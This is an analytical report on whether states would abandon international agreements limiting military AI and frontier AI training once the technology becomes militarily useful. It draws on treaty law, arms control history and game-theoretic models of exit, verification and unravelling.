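# Whether international AI agreements would be abandoned once the technology becomes militarily meaningful

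## What the question is and how states leave agreements

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, build, hold or use. Most of these limits cover weapons that states already have, but some are set in advance. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre list things that states have restricted in this way, including blinding lasers, biological weapons, nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space, and military bases in Antarctica. Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing such advance limits for weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers have drafted a treaty that would restrict the development of the most capable AI systems. A long-standing doubt about all such agreements is that states may keep them only while the technology is of no use to them.

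Suppose that a government signs a treaty against autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Its army has no working ones, so it gives up nothing by signing. Eight years later, with the treaty unchanged, the army flies thousands of remotely piloted drones, and its enemy has learned to jam the radio link between drone and pilot. A drone that chooses its own target doesn't need that link, so keeping to the treaty now means forgoing every strike that jamming prevents. The disadvantage is greater if the enemy never signed or has begun to cheat. The question is whether the government would still keep to the treaty.

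The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was a 1972 pact between the United States and the Soviet Union that restricted defences against long-range missiles. *The United States' Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* (2002) records that the United States justified leaving partly by arguing that no treaty should stop it from "pursuing promising technology".

### When a limit begins to cost

An agreement is pre-emptive if it limits a technology before armed forces depend on it. A ban can still come early enough when a weapon already exists in a laboratory, or even in a few regiments, because, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, it may be easier to forbid what militaries do not yet rely on for their defence.

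A technology becomes militarily meaningful when a state expects a real advantage from using it or a real loss from forgoing it. This definition leaves room for argument because military value comes in degrees. Lamberth and Scharre rate a weapon's value by its effectiveness, any unique access it gives and whether it brings a decisive advantage in battle, and they weigh that value against how horrible states find the weapon. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, while most states have renounced poison gas, which has modest military value.

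A technology also becomes militarily meaningful at different times for different states. A country whose drones face heavy jamming may want autonomous ones years before a country at peace does. Governments don't always know whether a technology has reached that point. Before the First World War nobody could tell how useful gas would be, and Germany first used it hoping to change the course of the fighting at the front. Governments act on the advantage they expect, so a government may give up an agreement for a weapon that later proves disappointing.

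It is even harder to say when AI becomes militarily meaningful, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than the submarine. Software that sorts satellite pictures and software that steers a missile will reach that stage at different times, so it makes little sense to look for a single year for AI as a whole. One can instead ask whether a particular limit has begun to make a particular state give up something it cares about.

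### Six ways out

"Abandonment" covers at least six ways an agreement can stop restraining a state. The most orderly is withdrawal under the agreement's own terms, as when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. An agreement with an end date can also expire. The 1899 declaration against dropping explosives from balloons lasted five years, and several great powers declined to renew it.

A state that suspends an agreement formally remains a party but stops doing what it promised. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, the treaty that limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Johnson (2025) notes in *Sealing Pandora's Box* that the treaty had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension.

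A state can also reinterpret a rule, following its wording while violating its purpose. Before 1914, states had outlawed poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, so in Lamberth and Scharre's reading, Germany stayed technically within the law when it released chlorine from canisters at the Second Battle of Ypres.

States can also simply violate an agreement, secretly or openly. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. In the First World War, Germany openly broke an old rule of maritime law that required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried at first to obey the rule, but found that doing so exposed its submarines even to lightly armed merchant ships. In 1917 it announced that it would sink ships without warning.

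States often disagree about how to classify an act. Russia defended its suspension of New START partly by citing a general rule on changed circumstances. The United States called the suspension illegal, which would make it an open breach, and Johnson agrees that it violated the treaty.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes the case in which an agreement has achieved its purpose from the case in which a state wants to leave although it has not. Only the second is abandonment. START I, the 1991 treaty that capped each side at 6,000 strategic warheads, gave way to agreements with lower caps, so its end was not a failure of restraint. Outsiders can rarely tell from a treaty's text which case applies. Finke surveyed the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified a condition whose fulfilment would end the whole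 treaty.

Formal withdrawals are a poor measure of whether states have abandoned an agreement. None of the Biological Weapons Convention's 189 parties has ever withdrawn, but Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted that his country had violated it. Neither Russia nor the United States withdrew from New START, but after Russia suspended its participation and the United States took countermeasures, neither could use the treaty's inspections to check on the other. Johnson was already describing the treaty as "de facto defunct" before it expired on 5 February 2026.

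Counting withdrawals also tends to understate how often states abandon agreements. A state that withdraws has to announce it, usually explain why, and then wait while its rivals prepare. A state that wants to surprise its rivals with a forbidden weapon therefore has strong reason to break the agreement secretly instead, and withdrawals tend to come from states that do not mind being seen to leave. Adding every known breach to the count would still omit any that were never discovered.

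### The law of exit

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for keeping and leaving treaties. Parties must perform a treaty in force in good faith, and they may leave only as the treaty or the Convention allows. The United States signed but never ratified the Convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may withdraw from a treaty "in conformity with the provisions of the treaty", or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the right "may be implied by the nature of the treaty". A party withdrawing on either of those grounds must give the others at least twelve months' notice.

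Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties concerns a "fundamental change of circumstances", and a government might invoke it if a technology it had renounced suddenly mattered. This narrow rule applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were "an essential basis of the consent of the parties", and the effect of the change is "radically to transform the extent of obligations still to ...". A state also may not rely on a change that its own breach has produced.

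Article 62's requirement that a change be unforeseen is hard to meet for a pre-emptive agreement. States restrict a technology early because they foresee that it may become useful, so they can hardly call it unforeseen when it does. Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply to an AI agreement if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had. But if the negotiators had discussed that danger beforehand, they would have foreseen it too.

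A state that invokes Article 62 must also notify the other parties, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If another party objects, the states must seek a peaceful settlement. Separately, under Article 60, if one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate or suspend the treaty.

Most arms control treaties avoid these difficulties for their parties with a supreme-interests clause. The ABM Treaty was to be "of unlimited duration", but the same article let either side leave (US Justice Department 2009). The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has nearly the same clause. A party may withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country" (quoted in European Society of International Law, *What if Iran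 Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*).

The words "if it decides" let the state that wants to leave judge for itself whether extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The legal scholar Schwelb, quoted in *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, accepted that each state interprets the clause for itself but insisted that it must decide "in good faith". A government could not in good faith leave a limit on AI because of an unrelated dispute, such as one over fishing rights, and a weapon that had merely improved as expected would be hard to call "extraordinary". But no court has to approve the decision before it takes effect, so the good-faith requirement gives other states little more than grounds for protest. Many other parties refused to recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research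 institute, counts as the first use of such a clause in a modern multilateral arms control agreement.

The clause usually comes with a notice period, during which the withdrawing state must go on complying. The NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and New START require three months' notice. START I required six, as does the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*, a state withdrawing from the test-ban treaty must also name the events that it regards as jeopardising its supreme interests. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, a party could leave after the minimum term without giving a reason, but had to give two years' notice.

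### Three kinds of AI agreement

Governments already have non-binding declarations on military AI, such as the political declaration on responsible military use that the United States launched in 2023. These declarations set out good practice on matters such as testing and legal review. They are not treaties, so the Vienna rules on exit do not apply and there is no notice period. A government can abandon a declaration by disowning it or, more quietly, by remaining a signatory but skipping the tests. Such promises may still matter. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has made little difference to whether arms control succeeds, while the fear of rivals responding in kind has made a great deal of difference. But it is hard to say when a state has dropped a promise as loose as "appropriate" testing, and outsiders may not learn of it for years.

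No treaty on autonomous weapons exists yet. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus, gave experts two years to develop an instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). If the result is a binding protocol to the CCW, a party could leave on a year's notice, but a party at war when the year ended would stay bound until the conflict was over. Abandoning the protocol would mean fielding the weapons it forbids. A state might do this without withdrawing or admitting a breach, by having an operator approve each strike in two seconds and calling that human control.

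The most ambitious proposals would limit the training of AI systems, the process by which a system acquires its abilities from data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft's central provision is a limit on the computing power a developer may use in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. It prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. To make compliance checkable, it also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, outside monitored facilities.

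This proposal doesn't fit the account in which states sign an agreement because they lose nothing by it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what they would allow. The limit would therefore constrain developers from the first day, and they acknowledge that the United States would be giving up its technological lead. The agreement would still be pre-emptive in the military sense, because no army yet depends on the far more capable systems it is meant to prevent. But states would make sacrifices by signing it, so they would need a stronger reason to sign than indifference.

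A state would abandon a compute limit by training above it, whether after lawful withdrawal or in a hidden data centre. The parties could also abandon the limit together by raising it until it constrained nobody, which Finke treats as equivalent to ending the agreement. Finke proposes including relaxation conditions, which loosen the limits once the parties have met them, for instance by making enough progress on safety. Increases made under those conditions are part of the agreement, but parties that raise the cap because one of them has threatened to leave are gradually abandoning it.

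There are roughly three views on what states would do with agreements like these. The most pessimistic is that states sign early limits because they give up nothing by doing so, and will leave, evade or ignore the limits once they have to give something up. The second is that an early agreement can last, because it can keep armed forces from coming to depend on the technology and can make its use disreputable before anyone has much to gain from it. The third is that whether an agreement survives the arrival of a useful weapon depends on its terms for expiry, review, adjustment and exit.

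## The case that agreements are abandoned once they bind

The strategist Colin Gray thought arms control was doomed because states that expect to fight are reluctant to give up anything that might win the war, while states that trust each other have little need to limit each other's weapons. In *House of Cards*, Gray (1992) examined the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear initiatives that began in 1969, and concluded that their success or failure merely reflected the state of international relations.

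The paradox suggests that rivals can agree to forgo a technology that doesn't work yet, while the agreement is unimportant, but can't keep the agreement once it matters. But Gray's reasoning depends on political hostility, so it allows for limits on a useful weapon to last if the rivals become friendlier. It also doesn't explain how an agreement that both sides once wanted breaks down. Political scientists who study treaties and bargaining offer explanations for that.

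### Why a good record of compliance proves little

Most states comply with most of their treaties. In the early 1990s a group of scholars, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, found this encouraging and argued that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They held that states usually fall short because of vague wording, a lack of means or a change in social and economic conditions, and that consultation works better than punishment.

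Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, replied that these conclusions were "dangerously contaminated by selection problems". Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they mostly choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. The paper illustrates this selection effect with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She finds equally few mistakes at concerts in her own district and in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

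Downs and colleagues call the difficulty of a treaty its depth, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without one. In their example, two states with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and if one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a while. The threat of two periods without cooperation is enough to support a cut of 5 per cent. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so the threatened suspension has to be longer. In this example, even the threat of ending cooperation for ever can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

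Downs and colleagues argue that the arms agreements of the Cold War mostly required little of the states that signed them. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze Soviet and American launchers for intercontinental missiles at roughly the existing number but let both sides improve the missiles. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues admit that three later agreements did make deep cuts without provisions for enforcement: START I, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. They reply that these cuts look deep only in comparison with what the old Soviet Union would have built, and that state had ceased to exist. This reply is weaker for the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before it collapsed.

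The argument is especially strong for pre-emptive agreements. When governments deepen a tariff treaty by negotiating further cuts, they can strengthen the penalties at the same time. But a ban on an immature weapon deepens without any negotiation, as engineers make the weapon work. The parties may have signed the equivalent of a 5 per cent tariff cut, with penalties to match, and find ten years later that the same penalties must enforce the equivalent of a 40 per cent cut.

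Governments may also want weak penalties. Writing about trade, Downs and colleagues suggest that political leaders set penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to let themselves cheat when domestic pressure becomes intense. A government that can't tell whether it will one day need a weapon has a similar reason to want an easy way out, which the supreme-interests clause provides.

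States sometimes keep agreements that bind them. After 1978 an international convention required oil tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and took up cargo space. Compliance was nearly perfect, because ports could turn away or detain a tanker without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. Downs and colleagues conclude that agreements requiring large changes in behavior usually need strong enforcement. The pessimistic case about AI therefore also depends on the premise that nobody can enforce an agreement against a great power the way ports enforced this one against tankers.

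### Promises that a stronger state would not keep

States that both gain from mutual restraint may still be unable to adjust their agreement as the technology develops. A standard explanation comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One of its answers is that when power is shifting, the state about to become stronger can't bind itself not to use its strength later, and its rival knows this.

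An example with invented numbers illustrates Fearon's model. Two states divide something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's share at 0.9 of this year's. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only 30 per cent from next year. War would reduce its payoff by 2. If it fights now, it can expect half of a stream worth 10, minus the 2 lost to war, which makes 3. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most everything this year. From next year the rival will use its new strength to demand 0.9 of each year's total, because fighting would then be worth no more to the declining state than the remaining 0.1 a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, so the declining state fights now. Both states would prefer a lasting settlement, but the rising state cannot guarantee one.

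In general, if p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, d is the discount factor (the value today of one unit next year) and C is the declining state's cost of war, the declining state attacks when

d·p₂ − p₁ > C(1 − d)²

Fearon stresses that a declining state can attack a rival even when the two understand each other perfectly. It attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it suspects the rival of greed or expects an invasion. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism operates in preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as strategic territory.

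Arms agreements face the same problem. A government that will soon have a working autonomous weapon can sincerely promise never to field it. But once the weapon works, the government can threaten to leave the agreement unless it gets better terms, and a rival that expects this will put little trust in the promise now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI systems far beyond human ability and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state obtains them.

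However, shifting power can also give states a reason to make an agreement. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, because this may avert a preventive attack. A weapons limit can serve this purpose if the rising state can't quickly reverse it.

### Why rivals refuse the inspections they need

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is verification. An agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but inspectors looking for a forbidden weapon also see things such as weak defences or the layout of a base. A state will refuse inspections that reveal information that would help the other side win a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

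Their model gives a condition under which a state won't arm in secret. In slightly simplified notation, it is

d[q + m(1 − q)]S ≥ d·q·G − b

Here q is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and m is the chance that monitoring exposes the work if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, and also the most the monitoring side can offer as a reward for compliance. G is the advantage of being newly armed over being caught and punished, and b is the cost of the secret work. The left-hand side is the expected loss from exposure, and the right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating.

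Suppose, again with invented numbers, that d is 0.9, q is 0.2, S is 2 and b is 0.2. If the weapon would bring an advantage of 4, the agreement holds as long as monitoring catches at least about 11 per cent of unfinished attempts in each period. If the advantage doubles to 8 and nothing else changes, monitoring has to catch about 61 per cent. So an early agreement that relies on satellites and spies may need inspectors by the time the weapon is useful, when the parties have more to hide.

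Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in negotiations between the World Wars, during the Cold War and between the United States and Iraq. Between the wars, states limited large warships, whose construction spies could watch, but not aircraft, because nobody could clearly separate military aviation from civilian aviation. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for anything that is small, quick to build or similar to civilian equipment. They say cyber weapons, for example, are harder to limit than warships, and AI software would seem to share the difficulty.

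This evidence mainly explains why states fail to make agreements, and less directly why they leave them. One of Coe and Vaynman's results even counts against the pessimistic view. If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat, because the other side would see any cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a deal. On this account, states can reach an agreement even on a useful weapon if they can monitor each other closely enough without making themselves vulnerable.

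### Dodge and Hochberg on AI

The most direct statement of the pessimistic view for AI is *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), by Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They predict that "states will undermine any meaningful international regulatory framework that actually restricts their ability" to advance their interests. They argue that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI for its economy as well as its wars, so it would lose too much by keeping to a limit that really restrained it.

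They think China favours international limits on AI because it intends to cheat on them, while American law and institutions would make the United States comply. China is also behind in the most capable models and the hardware that runs them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other parties knew about and did not punish, and to the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance.

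The middle of the article adds that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, and that AI offers nothing suitable to count. The same model can draft a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. The article puts the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero". It recommends that the United States instead deny its rivals advanced chips, cloud access to them and the tools for making them. It suggests that, with proper controls, the present chokepoints could last towards the longer end of the estimated five to ten years. According to a note in the article, the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote this middle section from ideas raised in a conversation with one of the authors, and both authors edited it. Its arguments are therefore better judged on their merits than counted as the independent findings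 of two specialists.

Dodge and Hochberg give reasons to distrust China, but they have no direct evidence of how it would treat an AI agreement that limited both sides. Their analogy with Versailles is loose, since the victors imposed that treaty on a defeated Germany, which never saw the limits as being in its interest. Their case against treaties is also in some tension with their alternative, which is to deny China advanced chips. If those chips are scarce and visible enough for the United States to withhold, inspectors could count at least some of them. The article reports that chips and cloud access already leak past existing controls, which is a problem for denial as well as for a treaty. A treaty would have the added difficulty of accounting for chips already inside each country, as well as those crossing borders.

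### When leaving pays: an illustration

According to the arguments so far, a government would weigh several things before leaving an agreement. A small illustrative model, invented for this report, combines them.

A state is party to an agreement and considers leaving. If it leaves, it gains v a year during a head start of L years, until its rival catches up. It pays an exit cost c once, when it leaves. After the head start both sides are in an arms race, which costs the state k a year for ever. The discount factor d says how much it values next year compared with this year. Staying in the agreement counts as zero. The state stays as long as

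v(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) ≤ c + k·d^L/(1 − d)

The left side is the present value of the gains during the head start. The right side is the exit cost plus the present value of all the later years of racing.

If d is 0.9, L is 2, k is 1 and c is 2, two years of gain are worth 1.9v. The arms race costs 8.1 in today's terms, and the exit cost brings the total to 10.1. The state therefore stays in the agreement until the weapon is worth more than about 5.3 a year (10.1 / 1.9), over five times the annual cost of the race.

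These numbers support a modest version of the pessimistic view. As the technology improves, v rises, and if it rises far enough the state leaves. But the agreement still holds at a value of 3 or 4 a year, when the weapon is already militarily meaningful. About four-fifths of the deterrent to leaving comes from the arms race that would follow, and the rest comes from the exit cost.

### How an expected end brings the end forward

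The prospect of an arms race deters a state from leaving an agreement only if staying would avoid the race. Suppose both sides expect the agreement to end in five years whatever they do, and expect to start racing at the same moment, so that neither has a head start. The state will then bear the costs of racing from the sixth year whether or not it leaves now. Leaving now adds only the costs of racing in years three to five, about 2.2 in today's terms. With the exit cost the total is 4.2, and the value at which the state leaves falls from 5.3 to about 2.2.

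| How long both sides expect the agreement to last | Yearly gain above which a state leaves |
|---|---|
| Indefinitely | 5.3 |
| 20 years | 4.7 |
| 10 years | 3.5 |
| 5 years | 2.2 |
| 2 years | 1.1 |

This can set off what game theorists call unravelling. Suppose the weapon is worth 1 a year when the states sign, and everyone expects its value to grow by 0.6 each year. A state would leave an agreement that both sides expected to last once the weapon was worth more than 5.3. The value will pass that level in the eighth year after signing, so the agreement seems likely to end then. But in the third year, with only five years left, a state gains by leaving if the weapon is worth more than 2.2, and it is already worth 2.8. Both governments can work this out, so they expect the agreement to end in the third year. That gives them reason to leave in the first year, when the weapon is worth 1.6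 and two years remain. If the agreement will last only one year, a state does better to leave at once. The agreement therefore collapses while the weapon is worth less than a fifth of the original 5.3 threshold.

The collapse depends on a date that both sides can foresee. If they instead think the agreement has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, the threshold falls from 5.3 to about 2.8 and stays there, so the agreement is weaker but doesn't unravel step by step. Governments rarely know when a technology will mature, and this uncertainty helps them sustain an agreement.

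Fear of being left behind can also lead a state to leave an agreement early. Suppose the weapon is worth only 1 a year to a cautious government, but the government would lose 10 a year for two years if its rival left first, and could avoid this loss by leaving now. Using the same costs as before, it leaves if it thinks the chance of its rival leaving next year is more than about one in three, even though it would much rather the agreement lasted. Its rival may be making the same calculation, and each may read the other's precautions, such as research or stockpiling, as preparation for leaving.

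On the other hand, a state that quits the agreement out of fear is certain to start the race it feared. In the example, quitting leaves it 8.2 worse off overall, so if it thinks the rival will probably stay, it should stay too. Fear can therefore preserve the agreement or end it, depending on what each government expects the other to do.

### A usable head start and a rival who can be outrun

A state benefits from leaving only if it gains something during its head start that it can use before the rival catches up. Two years of superiority in a weapon may let it win a war or force a concession. If the superiority does neither, the state has started a permanent arms race in exchange for two years of comfort. If the rival can match the new weapon almost at once, the left side of the inequality shrinks to nothing, and no value of v makes leaving worthwhile.

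The model also assumes that the state considering exit can get ahead. Dodge and Hochberg describe a race in which the United States leads and China follows. A country that is behind gains little by openly leaving a limit that holds back the leader, because leaving also frees the leader from it, so it does better to stay in and cheat. The leader has a stronger motive to leave openly. The two sides would therefore probably abandon an AI agreement in different ways, and the model covers only open withdrawal. Coe and Vaynman's condition, under which the outcome depends on monitoring, applies to cheating.

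The race may be more harmful than the model allows, because the model treats it as a fixed annual expense, and armed rivals sometimes fight. In a formal model of arms races, Fearon found that the earlier a state departs from the expected path of the race, the greater the risk of war. His later article, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), describes a feedback loop in which a state that arms to deter others makes peace less valuable to itself, which threatens its neighbours and gives them reason to arm. If governments take these dangers seriously, they will accept a tighter limit than the illustration suggests, and the danger of moving early makes unravelling less likely.

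### Repeated dealings

The most common theoretical reply to the pessimists is that states interact repeatedly. A state that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation tomorrow, so patient states can sustain restraint even though each would cheat if they met only once. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. The illustration above uses a simple form of it, since the state stays in the agreement mainly to avoid an endless race.

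The folk theorem proves that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen. *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work When It Is Mostly Needed?* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) starts from the observation that history is full of arms races and wars, even though standard theory suggests that states should cooperate over arms because they deal with each other repeatedly.

Fearon describes a case in which repeated dealings can't sustain cooperation. He compares two states to gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but would rather both live than fight it out. Neither can rely on punishing a betrayal afterwards, because the betrayal may kill him. If a government believes that a rival's AI breakthrough would leave it permanently defeated or helpless, the prospect of retaliating later gives it very little protection. If it expects only to be worse off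 for a few years, the ordinary logic of repeated dealings applies. Much therefore depends on how decisive governments believe the technology to be, and they may act on that belief even if it is mistaken.

### Governments that do not act as one

The illustration treats a state as one person with steady preferences. Real governments contain armed forces that want the weapon, finance ministries that don't want to pay for it, and leaders who may not be in office when the arms race arrives. A leader who cares less about the distant future will leave the agreement sooner. If the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.7 with everything else unchanged, the threshold drops from 5.3 to about 2.1.

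Domestic politics can also strengthen an agreement. Coe and Vaynman report that during the INF Treaty negotiations, the Soviet military opposed inspections as a threat to security. The political leadership decided that the officers were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence, and overruled them. If the military had prevailed, the Soviet Union might never have signed the treaty.

American critics of arms control complain that their own government stays in agreements too long. In the foreword to a study of arms control, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) says that Washington tends to go on observing agreements, in letter and in spirit, long after its opponents have stopped. It blames a belief that negotiating will itself improve relations, which makes officials reluctant to put the process at risk. Dodge and Hochberg make a similar complaint about American institutions. If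 they are right, at least one great power stays in agreements that put it at a disadvantage, even when the other side cheats. That fits a general law that states abandon agreements once they bind less well than it fits a narrower claim, that closed governments with weak domestic law cheat on binding limits while open ones comply too long. Even the narrower claim has to allow for the ABM Treaty, which the United States left openly and lawfully when it wanted the defences the treaty prohibited.

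### What would count against the view

Almost no evidence could disprove the slogan "either impossible or unimportant", because an agreement that breaks down can be called impossible and one that lasts can be called unimportant. To test the view, one has to decide how much an agreement demands before looking at whether it survived. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing the treaty's limits with the forces a state had when it signed, or with the rate at which it had been building them. For a weapon that didn't exist at signing, one would look for later evidence that the state wanted it, such as successful tests, requests from commanders and money set aside by a defence ministry.

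A clear counterexample to the claim that binding agreements always fail would be a state that had a working weapon within reach, expected a large advantage from it, faced a rival who would have needed years to respond, and still kept to the agreement for a long time without much threat of punishment. One such case would refute the claim, and several would cast doubt on the weaker claim that binding agreements usually fail. A long-standing ban on a weapon that nobody had much use for is not a counterexample.

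The unravelling argument can be tested separately. If the reasoning is right, parties to an agreement with a known end date should start to break out well before that date, and sooner when the forbidden technology is improving quickly. If they regularly keep to the limits until the last day, either governments don't reason backwards or leaving has worse consequences for them than the illustration assumes.

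## The case that early agreements can hold

Supporters of early agreements think that a state's reasons for restraint can grow after it signs, or that a rule made in time can keep its desire for a weapon from growing. Pessimists expect the desire to grow while the reasons for restraint stay the same. Supporters rely on four mechanisms, any of which could work alone. States that can't foresee who will win may accept fair terms. States may ban a weapon before anyone has a stake in it. A rule may make the weapon disreputable. And a technology may be so dangerous to its owner that no state would gain by breaking the agreement.

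### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Suppose governments are discussing a ban on machines that hunt submarines without human control. Any of them might end up with the best machines or the most exposed submarines. A government that can't predict its position has reason to ask whether it could accept the ban in either case.

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this condition the veil of uncertainty, and used it to explain how people with conflicting interests can agree on a constitution. The political scientist Oran Young applied it to treaties. *Political leadership and regime formation* (Young 1991) contrasts it with the veil of ignorance in John Rawls's theory of justice, behind which people don't know their own place in society. In Young's account, governments know who they are but struggle to predict "how specific institutional arrangements will affect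 their interests over time". The longer a rule will last and the more situations it covers, the harder that prediction becomes.

Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, turned the argument into a model of two countries with a shared pollution problem. Country i gains θᵢ from each unit of pollution that either country removes, and pays cᵢqᵢ²/2 to remove qᵢ units itself. Kolstad measures the difficulty of a deal by the payment a reluctant country would need before it accepted the plan that is best for the two together. If c is 1 for both countries, moving from acting alone to the joint plan changes country i's payoff by

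θᵢ² − θⱼ²/2

where j is the other country. Take the case in which neither knows its θ and both expect 0.5. Each expects to gain 0.125, so neither needs paying to join. Now let them wait until they learn that one has a θ of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The first would gain 0.62 from the joint plan and the second would lose 0.28. Together they have more to gain than before, but the second country will refuse unless the first compensates it.

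The effect depends on what countries are uncertain about. Finus and Pintassilgo's *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* analyzes a similar model with many countries. When there are at least four countries, three join the agreement if they don't know how the benefits will be divided, but only two join if they do. When the countries are unsure only about the size of a benefit they will share equally, three join either way, and knowing more makes them better off. With payments from winners to losers and nine or more countries, the original result reverses, and the agreement is larger when everyone knows who gains.

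In these models, governments' uncertainty about who will lead in a technology helps, but uncertainty about how much the technology will be worth does not. Governments already have some idea who leads in AI. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A lead that short doesn't settle who will be ahead in ten years, but it leaves governments less uncertain than they were.

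*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It suggests that the United States and China could agree now that whichever builds it first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. But the paper acknowledges that once one country has won, it no longer has any incentive to share. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* discusses other deals that are feasible only while the outcome is unknown, and recommends thinking harder about safeguards and ways to void such deals.

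Uncertainty about who will win can therefore explain why states sign a fair agreement, but not why the winner would keep it. Fearon's commitment problem begins just as that uncertainty ends. To last, the agreement must give the parties leverage over the eventual winner before they know who it will be, for instance by placing the means of building the technology under joint control.

Uncertainty about whether it will need a weapon can also lead a government to hedge, either by refusing to sign or by signing and continuing its research. Kolstad reports that the economist Richard Cooper studied a century of public health agreements and concluded that countries seldom cooperate systematically while the costs are positive and the benefits uncertain. Governments may also predict their future position well enough to write rules in their own favour. *Magna Carta Club*, a post on an economist's blog,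 makes this objection to Buchanan, arguing that most constitutional rules permanently lock in existing advantages.

### Acting before the weapon has defenders

Once an army has adopted a weapon, officers build careers on it, companies depend on the contracts, and planners write doctrine that assumes it will be available. All of them will oppose a ban. If the ban comes first, these groups never form, and a government that later considers leaving the agreement faces less pressure at home to do so.

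An early ban may also shorten the head start of a state that leaves. A state without prototypes or trained crews can't field a weapon on the day it withdraws, and its rivals can start work when they see it start. In the earlier illustration, cutting the head start from two years to one raises the threshold for leaving from 5.3 a year to 11 a year.

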